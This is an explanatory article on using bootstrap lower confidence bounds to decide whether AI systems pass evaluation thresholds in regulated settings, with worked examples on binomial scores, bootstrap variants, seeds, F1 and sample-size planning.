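# Bootstrap Lower Confidence Bounds for Passing or Failing AI Systems in Regulated Decisions

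## What a pass threshold decides, and why a raw score is not enough

A gate is a rule, set in advance, that lets an AI system proceed only if its test results meet a threshold. Gates matter most in regulated work such as lending, medicine and fraud control, where a bad system harms people who never chose it and the organisation may later have to explain to a regulator why the system went live. The simplest gate compares the test score with the threshold. A stricter gate uses a lower confidence bound, a figure somewhat below the score that allows for luck in the choice of test cases. One common way to compute this bound is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the cases already tested.

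### From test items to a verdict

A test item is one case, such as a question, a document or a patient record, that an evaluator scores, often as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Evaluators who care about several qualities, such as accuracy and safety, score each one separately. Each quality is a dimension, and the average of the item scores on it is its dimension score. For example, a system that answers 87 of 100 test items correctly has a dimension score of 0.87 for accuracy. If the accuracy threshold is 0.80, the system passes the simplest gate by seven percentage points.

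People have to set the threshold before they see the results, or they can move it to fit them. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes an evaluation system, piloted at a global bank, in which the business owner, the model owner and the risk function agree on thresholds before anyone unblinds the scores. Writing the thresholds down also exposed a target for irrelevant sentences (under 55%) that was looser than the minimum (under 50%), when it should have been stricter.

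The test items need similar protection. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of cases to decide which of an AI agent's answers a human should review, then freezes that policy and judges the result on held-out cases. A qualification set consists of held-out items used only once, to judge a system that no longer changes. The paper's gate covers the agent together with its reviewers, which affects the verdict. On a clinical-audit task, two models with nearly equal accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%) needed humans to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to qualify at the same 76% target.

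### The score on the test and the score in use

The score of 0.87 is a point estimate, computed from the test items with no allowance for sampling error. The organisation cares about the true score, which the system would get on the whole population of cases that the items represent, but nobody can observe it.

In language-model evaluation, this distinction owes much to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Miller assumes that a test's questions are a random sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The average of the observed item scores, s̄, then estimates μ, the expected score on a new question from that population. Anthropic's plain-language companion, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the population a "question universe" and the sampling error the "luck of the draw".

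Another 100 equally suitable items would contain a few more or a few fewer hard cases, and the score might come out at 0.84 or 0.90. The standard error measures the size of this scatter. For right-or-wrong items, Miller gives the usual formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), which here is √(0.87 × 0.13/100), or about 0.034. The score on a test of this size is typically about three points away from the true score, so the seven-point margin is about two standard errors.

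A raw score is uncertain even when a system always gives the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two such models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each newly drawn question has an even chance of being one that A gets right, A's total has a standard deviation of five questions, so B's two-question lead is weak evidence that B is better. Wang calls this variation data noise. Prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, adds to it.

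If the requirement is 80% on these particular items, the system has met it. Some tests do work that way, such as Wang's example of a driving theory exam with published questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the latter has to allow for the selection of items. Regulated decisions concern next year's applicants and patients, so the pass threshold should apply to generalized accuracy. The estimate still depends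 on the source of the items, so if all 100 came from one easy branch of the business, it would measure accuracy only on easy cases.

### What the raw score lets through

A false pass occurs when the gate passes a system whose true score is below the threshold, and a false fail occurs when it does not pass a system whose true score is above the threshold. If the gate uses the raw score, short tests produce many errors of both kinds.

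Set the threshold at 0.80 and take a system whose true score is 0.75. On 20 items it needs at least 16 right answers. The binomial formula gives chances of about 19% for exactly 16, 13% for 17, 7% for 18, 2% for 19 and 0.3% for all 20, which add up to about 41%. The same sum for other true scores and test sizes, on the assumption that the items are independent, gives the chance of passing on the raw score:

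| True score | 20 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 41% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 56% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 83% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Larger tests more reliably fail the system at 0.75 and pass the one at 0.85. A system exactly at the threshold still passes about half the time, however many items the test has. It passes more often on short tests because landing exactly on 16 of 20 counts as a pass. A system with a true score of 0.799 passes almost as often on 1,000 items, and every one of those passes is false. Adding items narrows the range of true scores in which chance decides the result.

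One score in the bank pilot fell in this band. The pilot's metrics included guidance recall, the share of mandatory credit-policy items that a checking step caught. Wider use without extra controls required a score above 80%. Meta's Llama 4 passed with 95%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 scored exactly 80% and did not. It would have passed if the rule had been "at least 80%". Ali and colleagues call this distinction meaningless without an interval around the score, and they recommend grading more items.

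### Two rules for the same result

A lower confidence bound is a value computed from the sample so that, over repeated samples, it lies at or below the true score in a stated share of cases. That share is the confidence level, for example 95%, and the remainder is alpha. The two rules are then:

- Score rule: pass if the dimension score is at least the threshold.
- Bound rule: pass if the lower confidence bound on the dimension score is at least the threshold.

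Passing a system only if its lower confidence bound reaches the threshold limits false passes. If the system's true score is below the threshold, it can pass only when the bound is above the true score. A 95% bound is above the true score in at most 5% of samples, so a system that is not good enough passes at most 5% of the time, whatever the size of the test. This holds only if the bound's actual coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it lies at or below the true score, is at least 95%. Coverage may be lower on small test sets or sets of related items.

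Requiring the lower bound, rather than the raw score, to reach the threshold causes more false fails. On 100 items with a threshold of 0.80, a system needs between 86 and 90 right answers to pass, depending on the method and the confidence level. A system with 87 right answers, which passes easily on its raw score, may therefore fail. Even with the cutoff at 86, the system whose true score is 0.75 passes less than 1% of the time, down from 15% under the raw score rule. But the system at 0.85 passes only 46% of the time, down from 93%. The probability of passing a good system is the gate's power, and the straightforward way to raise it is to add test items.

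Measurement engineers face the same trade-off. They call the score rule "simple acceptance", which, as Roberts explains in a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, accepts any test result within the permitted range. The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the permitted limit and the limit applied in testing. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), gives the example of a factory where 90 of every 100 resistors meet specification. With slightly tightened limits, the inspection rejects seven of the 90 good resistors and accepts only one of the ten bad ones. The guide calls the chance of accepting a bad item "consumer's risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one "producer's risk", after whoever tends to bear the cost. With a given process and measuring system, lowering one risk raises the other. The bound rule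 amounts to a guard band that is wide for a 20-item test and narrow for a 1,000-item test.

In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) applied a bootstrap interval to a real system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. The stakeholders required its estimate to fall within an expert's range on at least 70% of images, and it did so on 35 of 42, or 83%. Resampling the images 1,000 times gave a 95% interval from 71.4% to 92.9%, so the system passes whether the threshold is applied to the raw score or to the lower bound. The lower bound passes narrowly, since 71.4% is 30 images out of 42 and 29 would be 69.0%. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the system could be considered for deployment, with continued monitoring.

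### Why one end of the interval decides

When higher scores are better, only the lower end of the interval affects whether a system passes, because a true score above the estimate harms nobody. The upper end in the deck-space case, 0.929, therefore does not affect the decision. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its lower end is a 97.5% lower bound, which is slightly stricter than a 95% one.

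For failure rates, such as the rate of missed frauds or invented facts, the risk is that the true rate is higher than the measured one, so the gate instead compares an upper bound with a ceiling. For the system with 87 right answers and 13 wrong ones, requiring the upper bound on its error rate to be at most 0.20 gives the same verdict as requiring the lower bound on its accuracy to be at least 0.80. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing healthcare decision-support systems before deployment, applies the same logic to each measure by requiring the whole interval to lie on the acceptable side of the threshold. In one example, the interval for an instability score had an upper end of 0.070, so the system passed with a ceiling of 0.075 and failed with a ceiling of 0.05.

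The other end of the interval is useful when a system has not passed. If high scores are good and the upper end is also below the threshold, the evidence suggests that the system is not good enough. If the interval contains the threshold, the test was too small to tell. Ali and colleagues set a minimum and a target for each metric, and flag a metric as under-sampled when its interval contains both.

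### Error bars in language-model evaluation

When Miller wrote in November 2024, AI developers usually printed the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was statistically significant. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, had popularised confidence intervals, but they were still unusual for ordinary question-and-answer tests, where Miller cited the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception. In Miller's example of two fictional models, raw scores seem to favour deploying "Dreadnought", which beats "Galleon" on two tests out of three, by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions and by 2.7 points on 2,500 multilingual mathematics questions. However, the 95% intervals for both of those differences include zero. Only the interval for Galleon's 2.5-point lead, on 5,000 mathematics questions, excludes it.

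Miller's interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the bell-curve approximation is inadequate below a few hundred items, a range that includes a 100-item gate.

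Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, 60,000 runs in all. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable. Software is no longer much of an obstacle to reporting uncertainty, since the Python library *evalci* (2026) turns a table of item scores into a confidence interval. Even so, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes adoption of this practice as uneven. Ali and colleagues prescribe gates on the conservative bound, but the bank pilot recorded neither sample sizes nor intervals, and its published verdicts rest on raw scores.

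## How resampling test items produces a lower bound

For a plain average, an evaluator can get a lower bound from a formula, such as Miller's, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the average. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented, instead computes the bound by resampling the items already scored.

### The algorithm

Start with n scored test items and a confidence level of 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% bound.

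1. Draw n items at random from the n test items, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items come up twice or more and others not at all. The result is one bootstrap resample.
2. Compute the score on the resample with the same procedure that gave the original score.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times. The number of repeats is B, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the B scores from lowest to highest.
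5. Read off the α quantile. With α = 0.05 and B = 10,000, this is the 500th lowest score, and it is the lower confidence bound.

The resamples reuse existing item scores, so there is no need to run the AI system again. Drawing 10,000 resamples of 100 items takes very little computation, even when each score took an expert an hour.

Equivalently, the system passes if fewer than 5% of the resampled scores fall below the threshold.

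### Ten partial-credit scores

Suppose a grader scores each of ten answers between 0 and 1. Items 1 to 6 earn 1, items 7 to 9 earn 0.75, and item 10 earns 0.25. The point estimate is 0.85, which is above a threshold of 0.80.

One resample might consist of items 3, 7, 7, 1, 10, 5, 2, 10, 9 and 4. Item 10, the bad answer, appears twice, items 6 and 8 are missing, and the average is 0.775. Another might consist of items 6, 2, 9, 1, 1, 8, 4, 3, 6 and 5, which average 0.95 because item 10 is missing. Item 10 is missing from about 35% of resamples.

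Ten items are few enough to calculate the whole distribution exactly. A resample scores 0.70 or less 4.1% of the time and 0.725 or less 7.2% of the time. The cumulative probability first exceeds 5% at 0.725, so the lower bound is 0.725 and the system fails. About 19% of resamples score below 0.80.

Most of the lowest scores come from resamples that contain item 10 three times or more. The bound therefore depends heavily on one bad answer, and a different set of ten items might have contained no bad answers or two.

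### Why resampling imitates new test sets

Ideally, the evaluator would score the system on thousands of fresh test sets from the same population and see how far the scores scatter around the true score. Because that is impractical, the bootstrap uses the observed items as a stand-in for the population and draws the new test sets from them. This is an example of the plug-in principle, which means substituting an estimate for something unknown. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that people do the same on a smaller scale when they use a formula with the sample's standard deviation in place of the population's.

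The resampled scores centre on the observed score, 0.87 in the running example, and drawing more resamples does not move them closer to the true score. Only their spread and shape indicate how far the observed score may be from the true score.

Resampling only approximates drawing new test items from the population. The observed items may not resemble that population, and Hesterberg warns that resampling does not overcome the weakness of a small sample. For an average score, the spread of the resampled scores is also slightly too small, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is about 5% with ten items and 0.5% with 100.

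The remaining problem, which matters most near the threshold, is that the spread of an observed proportion depends on the true score. On 100 items, a system with a true score of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.040. The resamples centre on 0.87, so their standard error is only 0.034. Resampling therefore understates how often a system exactly at the 0.80 threshold would score 0.87 or higher by chance.

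The resampling also has to copy the way the evaluator collected the items. If the test set contains 50 easy and 50 hard cases by design, each resample should draw 50 from each group. The bootstrap understates standard errors more when groups are very small. Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department that wanted to bootstrap a welfare-fraud survey with two people in each group, which would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of √(1/2). If items come in clusters, such as several questions about one document, the evaluator has to resample whole clusters.

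### The running example: 87 right out of 100

For right-or-wrong items, no simulation is necessary. Each draw picks a right answer with probability 0.87, independently of the other draws, so the number of right answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a success rate of 0.87. The lower tail of that distribution is:

| Resampled score | Share of resamples at or below it |
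|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.9% |
| 0.79 | 1.7% |
| 0.80 | 3.2% |
| 0.81 | 5.6% |
| 0.82 | 9.4% |

The running total first reaches 5% at 0.81, so the 95% lower bound is 0.81. The system passes by one point using this bound, compared with seven points using the raw score.

Only 1.7% of resamples score below 0.80. The binomial formula gives a 4.7% chance that a system with a true score of exactly 0.80 gets 87 or more right. The second figure bears directly on false passes, and it is almost three times the first. Both are under 5%, so the system passes either way, but the plain bootstrap overstates the evidence. Several refinements of the bootstrap try to correct this.

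### Four ways to read a bound from the resamples

Here, s is the observed score, s* is a resampled score, and q with a subscript is a quantile of the resampled scores, so q₀.₀₅ is the 5% quantile.

**Percentile.** The lower bound is q_α, the figure that the algorithm above produces.

The **basic** method, also called the reverse percentile, sets the lower bound at 2s − q₁₋α. If resampled scores rarely exceed the observed score by more than some distance, the observed score should rarely exceed the true score by more than that distance. In the running example, q₀.₉₅ is 0.92, five points above the observed score of 0.87, so the bound is five points below it, at 0.82.

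That is the wrong direction for high scores. The resampled scores have a longer tail below 0.87 than above it, and Hesterberg shows that with skewed data a correct interval should reach even further towards the long tail than the percentile interval does. The basic method swaps the two sides, so it reaches less far. Hesterberg advises teaching the method but not using it.

The **bootstrap-t** method computes the standard error, SE*, of each resample and the ratio t* = (s* − s)/SE*. The lower bound is s − t₁₋α × SE, where t₁₋α is the 1 − α quantile of these ratios and SE is the standard error of the original score. The method estimates this quantile from the test set and uses it in place of the usual 1.645. In the running example the quantile is 1.84, so the bound is 0.87 − 1.84 × 0.0336 ≈ 0.808.

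The method can fail when it divides by a resample's standard error. If the system gets nine of ten items right, about 35% of resamples contain only correct answers, so their standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined. DiCiccio and Efron (1996) warn in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* that the method can be numerically unstable and produce very long intervals, especially when the analyst resamples raw data, as here.

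**Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa).** The lower bound is again a quantile of the resampled scores, but at an adjusted level α₁ in place of α:

α₁ = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_α) / (1 − a(z₀ + z_α)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is its α quantile, which is −1.645 for a 95% bound. If z₀ and a are both zero, α₁ equals α and the result is the percentile bound.

The term z₀ corrects for bias. It is Φ⁻¹ of the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed score, so it is zero when exactly half of them do. The term a, the acceleration, corrects for a standard error that changes with the true score, which is the difficulty described above. To estimate it, the computer leaves out one item at a time and recomputes the score. With s₍ᵢ₎ for the score without item i and s₍.₎ for the average of these n scores, each item gets an influence value Uᵢ = (n − 1)(s₍.₎ − s₍ᵢ₎), and

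a = Σ Uᵢ³ / ( 6 (Σ Uᵢ²)^{3/2} )

For an average, Uᵢ is the item's score minus the mean. The running example has 87 items with U = 0.13 and 13 items with U = −0.87, which gives a = −0.037.

The bias term depends on how ties are counted, because about 12% of the resamples score exactly 0.87. If only scores strictly below 0.87 count, the share is 42.7%, z₀ is −0.185, α₁ is 1.6% and the bound is 0.79, so the system fails. MedCalc, a statistics program, also counts half of the ties, so that a symmetrical distribution gives z₀ = 0. The share is then 48.6%, z₀ is −0.036, α₁ is 3.4% and the bound is 0.81, so the system passes. Anyone who uses BCa on right-or-wrong items should check how the software treats ties, since the strict count leads to a correction for a bias that an average does not have.

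| Method | Lower bound | Bound for 87 of 100 | One-sided error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | q_α | 0.81 | 1/√n |
| Basic | 2s − q₁₋α | 0.82 | 1/√n |
| Bootstrap-t | s − t₁₋α × SE | 0.808 | 1/n |
| BCa, half of ties counted | q at level α₁ | 0.81 | 1/n |
| BCa, ties ignored | q at level α₁ | 0.79 | – |

Different methods give lower bounds from 0.79 to 0.82 on the same hundred answers, and the threshold lies inside that range. The organisation therefore has to fix both the method and the threshold before it sees the results, or someone can pick the method that gives the verdict they want.

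### What the error rates mean for a gate

The last column of the table shows how quickly each bound's actual error rate approaches the promised one as the test grows. Halving the gap between the two rates takes four times as many items if the gap is of order 1/√n, and twice as many if it is of order 1/n. DiCiccio and Efron compared BCa and bootstrap-t with the standard interval in this way. Hall (1988) examined seven bootstrap methods in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* and found the same two most promising.

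The slow error comes from skewness, and it matters more for a gate than for a published interval. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, restates Hall's formula for the bound s + z_α × SE, which is the normal approximation. The chance that the bound lands above the true score is

α − γ(2z_α² + 1)φ(z_α) / (6√n) + smaller terms,

where γ is the skewness of the item scores and φ is the height of the normal curve. For right-or-wrong items with a true score of 0.87, γ is −2.2. With 100 items the formula gives about 7.4% instead of 5%. In a two-sided interval the errors at the two ends cancel to this order, because one end misses too often and the other too seldom. A gate uses only one end, so nothing cancels. According to Hesterberg, the corresponding error of the percentile method is about two-thirds as large as that of the ordinary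 t interval.

Hesterberg also ran simulations on an exponential distribution, whose skewness of 2 is close in size to that of the running example but opposite in direction. Bootstrap-t needed about 100 observations for its miss rate on each side to be no more than a tenth above or below the intended 2.5%. The percentile method needed about 2,400, the ordinary t interval about 4,800 and the basic method more than 8,000.

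These results favour bootstrap-t and BCa, but they only partly apply to a 100-item gate. The theory assumes that the score can vary smoothly, whereas right-or-wrong scores on 100 items move in steps of 0.01. The table of resampled scores above therefore jumps from 3.2% to 5.6% in one step, with nothing at 5%. DiCiccio and Efron note that the advantage in small samples has been less striking when the analyst resamples raw data without assuming a shape for the population. For right-or-wrong items, the refined bootstraps offer little beyond an exact binomial calculation. They are more useful for partial credit and more complicated scores.

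### How many resamples, and why the seed matters

Resampling adds randomness of its own. A system with 85 right answers out of 100 should fail a 95% gate that requires 0.80 accuracy, because the exact binomial calculation puts 6.6% of resamples below 0.80. With only 200 resamples, the simulated share falls below 5% about 14% of the time, and the system passes. This happens less than 2% of the time with 1,000 resamples and practically never with 10,000.

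The usual advice was once much looser. DiCiccio and Efron recommend about 2,000 resamples for BCa, and Hesterberg cites a 1993 textbook by Efron and Tibshirani that considered 1,000 enough for confidence intervals. Those figures come from a time of slower computers, and they treat simulation error as small beside the error from the choice of items. Hesterberg argues for treating the data as given, so that two people who analyse the same data do not reach different answers. To have a 95% chance that a nominal 2.5% tail really lies between 2.25% and 2.75%, an analyst needs

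1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025,

which gives B of about 15,000. The same calculation for the 5% tail of a one-sided 95% bound gives about 7,300. Hesterberg suggests 10,000 for routine work and more when the result is borderline.

It also helps to choose B, the number of resamples, so that the quantile is one of the resampled values. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, showed that bootstrap-t keeps its faster error rate for any B, as long as the confidence level is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). This is why analysts often use 999 or 9,999 resamples. At 9,999, the 95% lower bound is the 500th lowest value. Hall adds that small values of B can make the intervals longer.

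A seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. With the same seed, data and software, the resamples are identical, so an auditor can later recompute the bound and get the same figure. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. If the verdict changes with the seed, the evaluator needs more resamples or, for right-or-wrong items, the exact binomial calculation, which doesn't use a seed.

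The seed should also be recorded before the evaluation. With 200 resamples, the system with 85 right answers has a 14% chance of passing on any one seed, so someone who tried ten seeds would have a 78% chance of getting at least one pass. Even with 10,000 resamples, the result can depend on the seed. In the running example, the BCa bound that ignores ties is 0.79, but the cutoff lies so close to a step in the distribution that roughly one seed in five would give 0.80 and a pass. An audit file should therefore list the seed, B, the method, the treatment of ties and the software version.

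### F1, AUC and other scores that are not averages

So far the bootstrap has mostly repeated what a formula could do. It becomes more valuable when the score has no convenient formula.

Suppose the 100 items are transactions, 20 of them fraudulent. The system flags 14 of the frauds, misses 6 and wrongly flags 7 honest transactions. That makes 13 errors and 87 correct answers, as before. Its precision, the share of flagged transactions that are frauds, is 14 out of 21, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of frauds that it flags, is 14 out of 20, or 0.70. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.68.

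F1 is not a proportion, so the formulas for proportions do not apply to it, as Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The bootstrap needs no formula specific to F1. The evaluator resamples whole items, each with its true label and the system's answer, and recomputes F1 each time. In this example, the 5% quantile of the recomputed values is roughly 0.53, about 15 points below the point estimate. The accuracy bound for the same hundred items is six points below its estimate. The gap is wider for F1 because F1 ignores the 73 honest transactions that the system correctly left alone and effectively depends on the other 27 items. A test set that looks adequate for accuracy can therefore be very small for F1.

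AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Each item is compared with many others, so the standard error formula for a simple average does not apply, but the resampling procedure stays the same. *RISED* applies BCa intervals to quantities even less like an average, such as the gap in AUC between patient subgroups, which was 0.262 on 99,492 diabetes records.

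Test set size and the choice of method still affect confidence intervals for these scores. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence intervals on 24 medical-imaging tasks with real model outputs. A reliable interval required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on factors such as the score and the task. Scores that average over classes with equal weight needed more cases than scores that pool all cases. The interval methods also differed in reliability and width across use cases.

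A resample may contain no rare cases. If only 3 of 100 transactions are frauds, about 5% of resamples contain none, and recall is undefined for them. Anglin excludes such resamples in simulations, and a gate needs a written rule for handling them. The bootstrap also works badly for scores that depend on very few items. Hesterberg notes that it is unreliable for medians in small samples and fails altogether for the maximum. By the same reasoning, it fails for the minimum, so it cannot bound a system's worst answer.

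### Repeating every data-dependent step

Step 2 of the algorithm computes the score with the same procedure that gave the original score. That procedure often includes more than averaging. The evaluator may have used the test items to choose the cutoff above which the system flags a transaction, or to select the confident cases on which to judge it. A new test set would have led to a different cutoff or selection. If the evaluator makes these choices once and keeps them fixed across resamples, the resampled scores leave out that variation. Each resample therefore has to go through every step that uses the test items.

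*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a paper from the company Squoosh about its own product, follows this rule for selected cases. The product uses a language model to predict, from screenshots, which of two web pages will win an A/B test, in which a site shows each version to some of its visitors. The model votes 16 to 20 times on each test. It names a winner only if one page leads by at least 60% of the votes, and abstains otherwise. It named a winner in 49% of 330 real tests.

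The score was Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no skill and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Each of the 10,000 resamples (seed 42) drew from all the tests, reapplied the 60% rule and computed kappa on the tests that remained. On all labels, kappa was 0.294, with a 95% interval from 0.112 to 0.470. According to Dooskin, the shortcut of resampling only the tests on which the model had named a winner makes the interval too narrow.

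How much the shortcut understates the uncertainty depends on the selection rule. If the cutoff is fixed in advance and each item qualifies on its own votes, the shortcut misses only the variation in the number of selected items. For accuracy on a 100-item test with half of the items selected, that adds only about 1% to the variance. The understatement becomes serious when the evaluator fits the cutoff to the data. The *Bootstrap* documentation page for eval-toolkit, an open-source evaluation library, says that refitting the decision threshold in every resample gives intervals 1.5 to 2 times as wide as keeping it fixed, but it gives no details of the tests behind that figure.

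Dooskin's own result has a gap of this kind. The 60% margin was one of four settings that the company examined after seeing the data, and the resamples repeated the 60% rule but not the choice among the four. The paper labels the result exploratory for that reason. The company then checked 109 tests it had not used for calibration, using a stricter rule that required all votes to agree. Only 33 tests qualified, and kappa was −0.100, against 0.349 for the same rule on the earlier data. Thirty-three tests are too few to settle the matter, and Dooskin calls the outcome inconclusive, but it does not support the earlier figure.

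Repeating the tuning within each resample widens the interval but doesn't remove the optimism that comes from tuning and testing on the same items. Hesterberg lists optimisation as a common cause of bias and shows that the percentile method includes bias twice, once in the original score and once in the resamples. The percentile bound on a tuned score can therefore still be too high.

The cleaner solution is to make the choices on other data. If the organisation fits the cutoff on separate items and freezes it before scoring the system on a qualification set, the cutoff is part of the system under test. The evaluator should then keep it fixed in every resample, because the pass-or-fail decision applies only to the system with that cutoff.

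## What the confidence level controls

Besides a method, the organisation has to choose a confidence level, and this choice can settle the verdict by itself. With the percentile method, a higher level takes a lower entry in the sorted list of resampled scores. For the system with 87 right answers out of 100, three common levels give these results:

| Confidence level | Alpha | Lower bound | Verdict at 0.80 | Right answers needed to pass | Chance that a system at exactly 0.80 passes |
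|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.81 | pass | 86 | 8.0% |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.80 | pass | 87 | 4.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.79 | fail | 88 | 2.5% |

The 97.5% bound falls exactly on the threshold, so the system passes at that level only because the rule is "at least 0.80".

The figures in the last column are 1.6 to 2.5 times alpha. They would be close to alpha if the percentile bound had its stated coverage, but resampling understates how much the score of a system at the threshold varies. With 100 items, a nominal error rate of 5% is 8% in practice.

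### Passing the gate as rejecting a hypothesis

A hypothesis test measures how surprising the data would be if a claim, called the null hypothesis, were true. For a gate, the null hypothesis is that the true score is at or below the threshold. The p-value is the chance that a system exactly at the threshold would score at least as high as the observed result. For 87 right answers this is 4.7%, the binomial figure from the previous section. The test rejects the null hypothesis at level alpha if the p-value is at most alpha, and statisticians then call the result statistically significant.

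The same test works for any hypothetical true score. A system with a true score of 0.79 gets 87 or more answers right 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% at 0.80 and 7.6% at 0.81. With 87 right answers, the test therefore rejects 0.79 and 0.80 at the 5% level but not 0.81. The p-value reaches 5% at a true score of about 0.801, which is the exact 95% lower confidence bound. This bound is the lowest true score that the test cannot reject, so it is above 0.80 exactly when the test rejects 0.80 and every lower score.

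Bowyer and colleagues describe the correspondence between hypothesis tests and confidence intervals for intervals based on the normal distribution, and note that a test and an interval share the same assumptions. If a bound is unreliable because the test set is small, replacing it with a p-value therefore does not fix the problem. For the bootstrap, the correspondence is only approximate.

A system just below the threshold can pass with probability up to alpha, and weaker systems pass less often. If the gate requires 87 right answers, a system with a true accuracy of 0.78 passes 1.6% of the time, and one at 0.75 passes about 0.2%.

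### Two meanings of "95%"

The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, so "95%" can mean either of the first two rows of the table above. In the bell-curve formula, the 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors below the score, and the 97.5% bound is 1.96 standard errors below it.

People often confuse one-sided and two-sided 95% bounds. *Promotion gate keys on lower_bound_95 (BCa bootstrap), not mean_score* (2026), a design record from a software project, changes a gate from the average score to a lower bound. It describes the bound as one-sided at 95% but defines it as the 2.5th percentile of the resamples, which makes it a 97.5% bound and the gate stricter than described. The opposite mistake, using the 5th percentile where the policy means the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, doubles the permitted false-pass rate. A policy can avoid the ambiguity by naming the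 percentile, such as "the 5th percentile of the resampled scores".

### How many items a good system needs

A gate's power, the chance that it passes a good system, depends on alpha, the number of items and how far the system's true score is above the threshold.

A common rule for choosing the number of items sets the margin of error equal to the gap that matters. Let p be the expected true score and δ the distance from p down to the threshold. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to δ gives

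n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / δ².

With p = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, n is 196, the figure Ali and colleagues give for a metric in their bank pilot. With 196 items, the lower end of the interval lies five percentage points below the observed score, so a system must score at least 0.85 to pass. A system whose true score is 0.85 passes only about half the time. The sample-size rule has no term for power, so using it amounts to planning for 50% power.

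For 80% power, the expected score has to lie further above the threshold. A normally distributed score lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. The gap δ therefore has to cover 1.96 standard errors for the bound and another 0.84 for bad luck:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ² = 7.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025 ≈ 400.

Clinical researchers use the same factor. Bishara, in *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin*, doubles it because a trial compares two groups, and gets 63 patients per group for a difference of half a standard deviation.

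Even 400 items is somewhat low, because the calculation uses the standard error of a system with accuracy 0.85, while a gate that limits false passes to 2.5% has to allow for the larger standard error of a system at 0.80. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a formula for the chance of approval that accounts for each separately. To pass, a system needs about nτ + z√(nτ(1 − τ)) right answers, where τ is the threshold and z is 1.96 for an alpha of 2.5%. Its chance of reaching that number depends on its own standard deviation. On 400 items the cutoff is about 336. A system at 0.85 averages 340 right answers, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and passes about 73% of the time.

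Solving the formula for n, with z₁ for alpha and z₂ for power, gives

n = ( z₁√(τ(1 − τ)) + z₂√(p(1 − p)) )² / (p − τ)².

For a threshold of 0.80 and 80% power, the approximate numbers of independent items are:

| True score | Alpha 5% | Alpha 2.5% | Alpha 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 2,400 | 3,100 | 3,900 |
| 0.85 | 370 | 470 | 610 |
| 0.87 | 180 | 230 | 300 |
| 0.90 | 85 | 110 | 140 |

The number of items needed depends far more on the true score's distance from the threshold than on alpha. Lowering alpha from 5% to 1% adds about two-thirds to the number of items, while lowering the true score from 0.85 to 0.82 multiplies it by more than six. Planning around an optimistic true score therefore produces a test that is much too small.

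A 100-item test that requires 87 right answers passes a system with a true score of 0.85 about 35% of the time and one with a true score of 0.90 about 88% of the time. If the system in the running example has a true score of exactly 0.87, it would pass on a fresh set of 100 items only 57% of the time, so failing such a test is weak evidence against a system.

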